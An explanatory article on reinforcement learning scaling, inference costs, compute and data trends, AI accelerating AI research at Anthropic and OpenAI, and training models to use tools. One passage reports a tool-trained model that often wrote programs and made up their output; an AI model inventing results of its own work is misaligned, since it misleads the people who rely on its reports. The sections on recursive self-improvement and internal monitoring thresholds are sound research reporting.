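Most of the recent gains in reasoning come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes one step of a variant of group relative policy optimisation in enough detail to follow. The main experiments were on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

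The program draws 48 problems and has the model attempt each one 16 times, for a total of 768 attempts. A checker compares each final answer with the known one. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The program subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage.

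If the model solves a problem in all 16 attempts or in none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about that problem from that step. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and developers have to supply harder ones as it improves.

To save time, some chips generate attempts while others update the model, so an attempt may come from a version several updates old. The program corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, up to a cap. Tiny rounding differences between the generating and training software distort these ratios, and the resulting errors can be mistaken for a limit of the training method. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer more precisely, the share of problems it was on course to solve in the long run rose from 52% to 61%.

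### How the returns to RL scale

With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, Khatri and colleagues found that results follow the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of unseen problems that the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that yields half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A and B are unrelated to the constants of the pretraining law. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The ceiling was higher for a larger model and also depended on the training objective. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

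*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions by extending two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model to nearly twice the compute used for the fit. The run on mathematics alone kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling of compute, while the run that added coding problems levelled off. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but much less accurate for coding and planning.

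People disagree about how much RL compute companies can afford. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written by the philosopher Toby Ord in November 2025, compares two curves OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, a competition for school students, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

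Ord argues that RL was still worth scaling up at first because companies started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had reached that point, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, after which further gains from RL would require large increases in total compute.

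Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the figure of 10,000 rests on only a few data points, and that the original axes had no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as the older form of the group method, although at a far smaller scale than o1. METR's time horizons kept growing rapidly from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which favours Epoch's position. But companies do not reveal how they divide their compute, so larger base models may have produced much of that growth.

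A more serious limit may be the supply of reliable rewards. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 500 tokens or 16,000, and Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. Much valuable work, including the kind of judgement METR found models weak at, has no automatic checker. Human graders are slow, and a model used as a grader passes its own mistakes on to the model being trained.

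Developers would not need rewards for such work if skills learned on mathematics carried over to it. Cheng and colleagues trained models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, which suggests that this transfer is unreliable. The models were small and the training runs short, so companies that train on a wide mix of tasks may see better transfer.

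Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches a model new methods or makes it choose familiar ones more often. They compared 16 solutions per question before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training narrowed the model's choices. But 12.7% of the solutions after training used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the 16 earlier ones. With only 16 samples, such a strategy may have been rare before training rather than absent. Even then, making a rare but correct method common helps a user who asks only once.

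### Longer answers and repeated attempts

Models can use more inference compute to reason for longer or make more attempts. Ord found that, across reasoning models and tests, scores commonly rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The first tenfold increase might raise the cost of an answer from one cent to ten, and the second from ten cents to a dollar. Some models stop improving well before 80%. RL made long reasoning worthwhile. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as the other.

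Repeated attempts follow a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 56% with 16 attempts and more than 99% with 100. The extra attempts help only if something can identify a successful one, as a test suite can in programming. For a question with a short answer, the harness can take the most common answer, but at a 5% success rate that answer will often be wrong. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts increase the cost without making success more likely.

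RL can therefore raise a model's success rate on one try while lowering it over many tries. On AIME problems from 2024, RL on mathematics raised the Qwen model's success rate on one try, but Cheng and colleagues found that the trained model solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than the original. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

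### Whether inference stays expensive

Ord concludes that if progress depends on ever longer reasoning, the best capabilities will come with a lasting cost to users, because inference costs recur with every request. His second essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, estimates that cost from a METR chart by dividing the cost of running a model on a task by the time a human would need for it. On this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as the human engineers. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full 90-minute horizon, the task length at which it failed half the time. At their most economical task lengths, o3 cost $40 an hour and Grok 4 cost 40 cents.

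Ord warns that the sample was small and that METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices. The high figures also come from runs near the limit of what each model could do, where more tokens add almost nothing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a task that takes a person twice as long should take a model about twice the tokens. Progress therefore depends on extra inference only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. A new model that does more at the same low fraction has improved in some other way.

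Epoch AI's main answer is that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, for roughly a third of the money. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch adds that the fall may slow, and that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in use.

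Prices per token have fallen even faster in some cases. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites prices falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year for a fixed benchmark score, depending on the score, but finds smaller falls among models with open licences. Epoch considers its own earlier price data a poor guide to this question because they don't account for how many tokens a reasoning model uses. Cost per completed task is the better measure.

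Ord describes buyers who always want the newest ability and will keep paying a high price for it, while Epoch describes buyers who need a fixed ability and will pay less for it each year. If a task costs ten times the human wage when a model can first do it, the model would become competitive after 12 to 17 months at Epoch's rates. Inference costs would then delay the economic effects of new models by a year or so, but not prevent them.

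### Chips and memory

How long computation can keep growing depends on its inputs. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that none of these is likely to stop the growth before 2030. It summarizes a longer study, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI. Its estimates of yearly growth, made in 2025, are below, with the total each would reach after three years.

| Input | Growth per year | After three years |
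|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4 to 5× | 64 to 125× |
| Capacity of all leading AI chips | 2.3× | 12× |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1× | 9× |
| Training datasets | 2.7× | 20× |
| Revenue of AI companies | 3× | 27× |

If these trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute used to train the leading models of 2025.

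The trends in the first two rows cannot both continue for long. Epoch AI notes that a frontier run used about 2.5% of all installed capacity in 2025, which left room for runs to grow faster than the total. But if runs grow by 4 to 5 times a year and capacity by 2.3 times, that share reaches 13% to 26% in 2028 and 40% to 120% in 2030. Longer runs or faster chip production could ease the problem, but several companies can't each use 40% of the world's AI chips for training, especially while also serving customers.

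Memory limits the size of model a company can offer to the public. Under Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^29 FLOP would produce a model of about 29 trillion parameters, which would take up 29 terabytes at one byte each. If every chip has 300 gigabytes of fast memory, holding the model would take about a hundred chips working together, and the text of each conversation would need further memory. Hardware that links so many chips closely is only now becoming common. A company may therefore be able to train a model some time before it can serve it cheaply, which is another reason to prefer smaller models trained for longer.

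### Power and money

Training runs in 2030 would need several gigawatts of power, close to the average demand of a large city. Epoch AI thinks power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028 and that the problem is solvable after that. Companies can build gas plants, or solar farms with batteries, without waiting for a grid connection, and they already split some training runs between sites. Getting enough power to each site is a bigger problem than world supply, since by Epoch's figures AI data centres would use between 1.2% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity in 2030.

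Investment is harder to forecast because it depends on what people expect from AI. Epoch estimates that a leading training cluster will cost $100 billion to $200 billion in 2030. A cluster trains many models, so each model's share of the cost would be only billions. If revenue kept tripling, AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, enough to justify the expense. But this argument is partly circular, because revenue grows as models improve, models improve as companies spend more, and investors fund the spending because they expect the revenue. A year of disappointing models or sales could interrupt this cycle, whereas a shortage of electrical transformers would only delay construction.

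Companies might also shift compute from training models to running them for customers. Epoch doubts this would slow training much, since companies have so far devoted similar amounts of compute to each, and better models make running them more valuable.

### Data, including images and video

For the same run of 10^29 FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires about 580 trillion tokens, roughly 400 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. At 80 tokens per parameter, which makes a model cheaper to run, the run would need more than 1,100 trillion. Epoch expects there to be enough public human-written text until at least 2027, but not necessarily until 2030. Developers can repeat text a few times, with less benefit each time.

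Images, sound and video add to the stock of training data, but by less than their token count suggests. In an hour-long video lecture, speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 12,000 text tokens. If a model takes in one frame a second and turns each into 256 tokens, the pictures add about 920,000, or 77 times as many. Most frames show the same lecturer in front of the same board. A model can learn a good deal from them about how people and objects look and move, but little about the proof on the board that it could not learn from the transcript and a few still frames. Video is therefore a large new source of data for models that have to see or control robots, but a much weaker substitute for text when the aim is better reasoning or wider knowledge.

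Synthetic data, which models write themselves, is more promising for reasoning. A model can attempt a million problems, and a program can keep the correct solutions for training. Epoch relies on this way of turning compute into data when it argues that a data shortage can be overcome. But like RL, the method needs a reliable way to check answers, and without one the errors stay in the training set.

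### When growth in compute might slow

Epoch argues that compute growth can continue because long trends have outlasted predictions of their end. The opposing argument is that each further step requires more power and money. If the 2022 to 2026 trend continued, the largest training systems would draw about 5 gigawatts in 2028. If construction and finance allow only 2 gigawatts that year and 5 gigawatts in 2030, compute growth would slow from 2027 or 2028, even without any dramatic failure. After that, spending can't keep multiplying unless AI revenue becomes a noticeable share of the economy. Otherwise, compute growth would fall towards the rate at which chips improve, historically about 35% a year.

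The slower path looks more likely for the last part of the period to 2029, mainly because training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Even that path is fast by the standards of most industries. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, it increases tenfold in 18 months. If it grew only as fast as chip capacity, by a factor of 2.3 a year, the same increase would take 33 months.

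### How much better algorithms add

Better algorithms get the same result from less computation. Estimates of their pace differ enormously because they hold different things constant.

| Estimate per year | What stays constant | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| about 3× | loss on a test text | 27× |
| about 6× | score across benchmarks | about 200× |
| 16 to 60× | a score that an earlier leading model reached | 4,000 to 200,000× |

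The lowest estimate covers pretraining and mostly uses models from before RL became important for reasoning. The second estimate counts more kinds of improvement because it uses benchmark scores, which also reflect fine-tuning and RL. The highest range measures how little compute later developers need to catch up. They can train on a stronger model's answers without counting the compute used to build that model. They also know that the result is possible and may tune their models to the tests. The most capable model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, so the lower estimates are a better guide to progress at the frontier. The higher estimates are more useful for predicting how soon other developers will match it.

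If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 a year, a cautious figure, then algorithms and hardware together multiply it by 13.5 a year when training runs grow 4.5 times, and by 6.9 when they grow 2.3 times. A tenfold gain takes 11 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. A marked slowdown in hardware would therefore make a tenfold gain take about a third longer, as long as algorithms kept improving at the same pace. They might not, because researchers test new ideas by training models, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. AI systems that do part of the research could instead speed up algorithmic progress.

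## How far AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. At Anthropic, scores on well-specified tasks have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for that attribution. The amount of work OpenAI's agents do is growing fast, but progress measured by OpenAI's own index is only slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend, and people still supply most of the main ideas.

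### The loop and its slowest step

A model that writes code and analyses experiments helps researchers find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a better model, which can then take over more of the research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), although some people reserve the term for research that AI does entirely alone. How much faster research goes overall depends mostly on the parts that AI doesn't speed up.

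Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and the other 40% takes as long as before. A project of 100 days now takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, so the whole goes about 2.2 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If AI does 60% of the work in AI research ten times as fast as people do, and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up about 2.2 times overall. Doing that 60% instantly would raise the overall speedup only to 2.5 times, while doing 80% of the work at the same tenfold speed would raise it to 3.6 times. At this point, widening the range of tasks AI can do therefore helps more than making it faster at the ones it already does.

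In the example, the unchanged work grows from 40% of the project's time to 87%. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and limit further progress. Compute is another limit. If an experiment occupies a team's chips for three weeks, an agent that writes the code in an hour instead of two days shortens the project by less than a tenth. Judgement can also be a bottleneck, because somebody has to choose which of many ideas is worth three weeks of compute.

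The formula assumes that the team keeps doing the same work, so it leaves out the benefit of the extra ideas people try when testing each one takes less effort. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions only because colleagues could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

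From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and it published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

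The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it covers newer models.

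METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a factor of around two. Its overall estimate, which also draws on the confidential evidence, is also about two, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute, but it had also been adding compute before October 2025. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also suggests that AI contributed, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

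METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic without AI assistance would now be improving at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the change in the scores, because no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have improved without Claude. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

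Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only early signs of fully autonomous contributions. This fits Anthropic's own automation index, in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from almost none earlier in the year. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), and none of the measured tasks ran without supervision. If the 26% is a share of working time, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of only 1.35 even if that share takes no time. Most of any doubling would have to come from help with the other 74%.

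METR also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that might stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. The finding covers only one company for one year, so growth in compute could still slow from 2027 or 2028.

### What Anthropic removed

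METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and under their agreement Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision, arguing that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*, 2026).

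Outsiders can examine the trend in test scores, but they have to trust METR about its cause and how long it may last. METR acknowledges that the public shouldn't have to trust it this much. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. Publishing the redacted data might not settle the question, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret it.

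The dispute over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research has practical consequences, because the company has committed to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which also read the private version, concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. Rodriguez gives METR's calculation from the private numbers as 1.97. Anthropic has since stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the twofold threshold and is evaluating the implications. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks of METR's report.

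### Whether progress really doubled

Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the scores show progress speeding up by a factor of only about 1.4. Ord could be right even if METR is right about compute, since a company's total compute can grow steadily while one model gets an unusually large share of it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the factor of two more seriously, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

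The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Catching up would be a much less worrying explanation, because the acceleration would end once Anthropic drew level with its rivals. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the Artificial Analysis index, so Anthropic has little catching up left to do. If its pace holds through 2027, catching up will become a much less plausible explanation.

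Doubling the pace of overall progress would also require algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which grows 13.5-fold a year if training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold. To double the pace, effective compute would have to grow by 13.5², or about 182-fold, a year. With the same growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve about 40-fold a year, which is 3.4 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic may have achieved this, but the calculation is a reason to take Ord's lower figure seriously.

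The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. METR warns that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. The index can also miss real gains. METR notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

New techniques can speed up progress even when AI does little of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes the arrival of those models. Their arrival can't by itself explain a second acceleration a year later, although improvements in how companies train them could.

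### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates than METR. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In the simple formula, a true twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work and none on the rest would only double the overall pace. People may also count time saved on work they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who asks Claude for a chart that would have taken a day by hand may record a day saved, even though nobody would have spent a day on it.

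METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Code output is a more objective starting point, but estimating research speed from it requires strong assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 0.4, eight times as much code multiplies output by about 2.3, with everything else unchanged. If half of the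 new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and output is multiplied by 1.7. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's resources they would give up rather than lose the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of compute. If output were proportional to headcount, a team willing to lose 40% of its people would in effect be estimating that the agents make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). The same calculation for compute gives 1.4. The true values would be lower if each additional person or chip adds less than the one before. These are still opinions about a hypothetical trade, but people probably answer more carefully when they have to say what they would give up than they do in a Slack poll, and the results are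 close to the lower half of METR's range.

### Agents and ideas at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its researchers use agents. The table shows their daily use in 2026, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, and the later ones come from TechRadar.

| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
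| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Until June, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By October they ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that at peak times more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and more than a tenth had at least 16.

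These figures measure what goes into research, so they would rise even if the agents spent half their time on useless experiments. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but notes that it had much more compute than in 2025. Some of the most convincing evidence comes from several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell this year, and one team stopped holding office hours.

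Part of the apparent acceleration may come from this growth in spending, which can't last at its current pace. Median use roughly quadrupled in the two months to October. If it kept quadrupling every two months, it would reach about $150,000 per researcher per day in April 2027. Once spending levels off, agents will have to improve for their contribution to keep growing. Separating the effect of better agents from the effect of bigger budgets requires knowing how performance changes with spending. Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed metrics for this in July.

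Progress in OpenAI's models has not accelerated as Anthropic's appears to have. OpenAI's models improved by 16.4 points a year on its in-house version of the ECI, only 17% faster than Epoch's rate. Epoch's period includes OpenAI's, so the comparison understates any change. Heavy use of agents also began only this summer, so some of its effects may appear in models that OpenAI has not finished. Even so, the surge in agent use has not yet led to a proportionate increase in capability.

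The origin of the ideas may explain some of the difference. OpenAI asked researchers where the key ideas behind two recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the key ideas for GPT-6 Astra, although models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the same researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

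Researchers also complained that agents produce sloppy work that needs close review and lack "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text agents produced in the year to August. One pretraining researcher still believed he judged ideas better than agents did but had no confidence that this would last. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

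### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster research doesn't necessarily keep getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more people, compute or other outside inputs. Whether it occurs depends on elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, the condition is

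E = e₁ + e₂ · e₃ > 1.

The direct effect of better algorithms on the discovery of further improvements is e₁, which is low if the easy ideas are found first. In the loop through AI, e₃ is how much a model's capability rises when algorithms improve, and e₂ is how much that capability speeds up discovery. If algorithms become twice as efficient while outside inputs stay fixed, their growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(E − 1). With E at 0.7, the growth rate falls by 19%. With E at 1.2, it rises by 15%, so the next doubling arrives sooner.

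In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, e₁ is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers, and AI has to make up the difference. Even fully automating research might not be enough, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the automated researchers improve. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower e₂ in the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.3 in one year, and a 15% gain multiplies it by about seven. The 9% estimate relies on gains reported by AI engineers, so if they overestimate their gains, as METR suspects, the true figure is further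 below 15%. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where compute kept growing throughout the period. AI's contribution can also matter without being self-sustaining. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress once, with no further speedup. Algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would then improve ninefold. Even if training compute grew only 2.3 times a year, effective compute would grow about 21 times a year, and a tenfold gain would take nine months instead of 14. That would more than offset the hardware slowdown that is likely towards the end of the decade.

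It is less clear how much of such a gain would reach other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI research needs from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A program can score much of AI research, for example by measuring a model's loss or the speed of its code. Models could therefore become much better at improving models, while their ability to help with work that can't be checked automatically improves at closer to the old pace.

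## How language models use external tools

Tools give a language model abilities that more training or longer reasoning could not, such as reading today's news or running ten million steps of a calculation without error. But models have to learn when a tool helps, and just giving them access to one can lower their scores. On long tasks, success depends heavily on whether the model detects and corrects its own mistakes.

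### One tool call, step by step

The harness puts each tool's name, function and inputs into the context before the user's request. Developers often add instructions on when to use each tool. The model processes all of this text as ordinary tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inefficient tool use, includes a prompt that instructs the model to use Python for mathematics and web search for facts, to check every calculation before answering, and to make as many calls as it needs.

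Suppose the task is to make 44 from the numbers 3, 7 and 11, using each of them once. The model reasons that 44 is four times 11, then writes a call such as

`calculator("(7 - 3) * 11")`

The harness recognises the call by its format, pauses the model and runs the expression. It then adds the result to the context:

`= 44`

The model continues from there and gives its answer. It generated every token of the call but none of the result, so when developers train a model to use tools, they usually leave the result out of the training update. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) did this in experiments with puzzles of the same kind, known as Countdown.

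A web search or a longer program works the same way, except that the result may be thousands of tokens long. If a call fails, the model receives an error message, which it can use to try again. Some harnesses also keep variables and files between calls, so the model can load a table once and examine it in several short steps.

### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Early systems could browse the web or use a calculator, but each needed its own design. In 2022 ReAct showed that a suitable prompt was enough. It prompted an existing model to alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, deciding at each turn what to do next. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this approach flexible because a developer can add a tool just by describing it. However, it was slow, used many tokens and gave unreliable results on long tasks.

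Toolformer, from 2023, instead trained the skill into the model's parameters. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the annotated text. Later projects used stronger models to write the training examples, and some covered thousands of real services.

By imitating examples, a model learns what successful tool calls look like, but a fixed set of examples rarely covers everything that can go wrong. Since about 2024, researchers have therefore added reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with its own sequence of calls, and training makes the sequences that end in a correct answer more likely.

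In Xu and Wang's tests on 1,024 new Countdown puzzles, a small model that had learned from examples solved 26.4% at the first try without a calculator. A version trained on examples with a calculator solved 35.8%, and the best RL method raised that to 66.0%. With a simpler RL method and the same training budget, the model reached 50.6% without the calculator and 56.6% with it. RL therefore improved results more than the calculator did on this task, which makes sense because a calculator corrects wrong sums but doesn't help choose which numbers to combine.

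### A training recipe from 2026

Larger reasoning models raise a different problem, because a tool can disrupt the way they already reason. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-Thinking access to Python on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0% even though it made almost no calls to Python, so just having the tool available seems to have disrupted its reasoning.

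The training recipe begins with imitation of a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote short pieces of code and built on earlier results. Another candidate teacher had almost the same accuracy but wrote long, self-contained programs, which were harder for a small model to copy. The recipe then selects problems on which the teacher did much better with the tool than without it.

The training data also had to include solutions without code. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained only on tool-using solutions, its BeyondAIME score without a tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It often still wrote programs and made up their output. Adding text-only solutions brought the score back up to 49.0%.

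The length of the imitation stage mattered too. The model first learned to make tool calls without benefiting from them, then learned to use the results, and finally began to copy quirks of the teacher, such as the length of its answers. Reinforcement learning worked after eight passes through the examples but collapsed after one pass or 16. It used International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems and rewarded only correct answers, with no bonus for using the tool.

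The results for the 30-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Test | Original model, no tool | Trained model, no tool | Trained model, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

On the first three tests, training improved the model by 5 to 6 points without tools, and Python added another 8 to 12. With Python, the model also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that scored 90.8% on HMMT and 76.8% on BeyondAIME without tools. On APEX, a set of olympiad problems, all the improvement depended on Python.

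The training used only mathematics, but some of the benefit carried over to programming and science. Scores rose from 61.5% to 73.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 71.2% to 75.4% on GPQA's science questions, which depend more on knowledge. Python helps less when the model lacks a fact, and a search tool would be the natural remedy.

### What a model can do only with tools

A language model can search for facts that arose after its training, such as this morning's exchange rate, which it could not work out by reasoning. It can save notes in a file to keep them beyond its current context. It can also write a program to get exact results, and run it to check that it works. If the model makes many attempts at a program, the harness can run each one and select one that succeeds.

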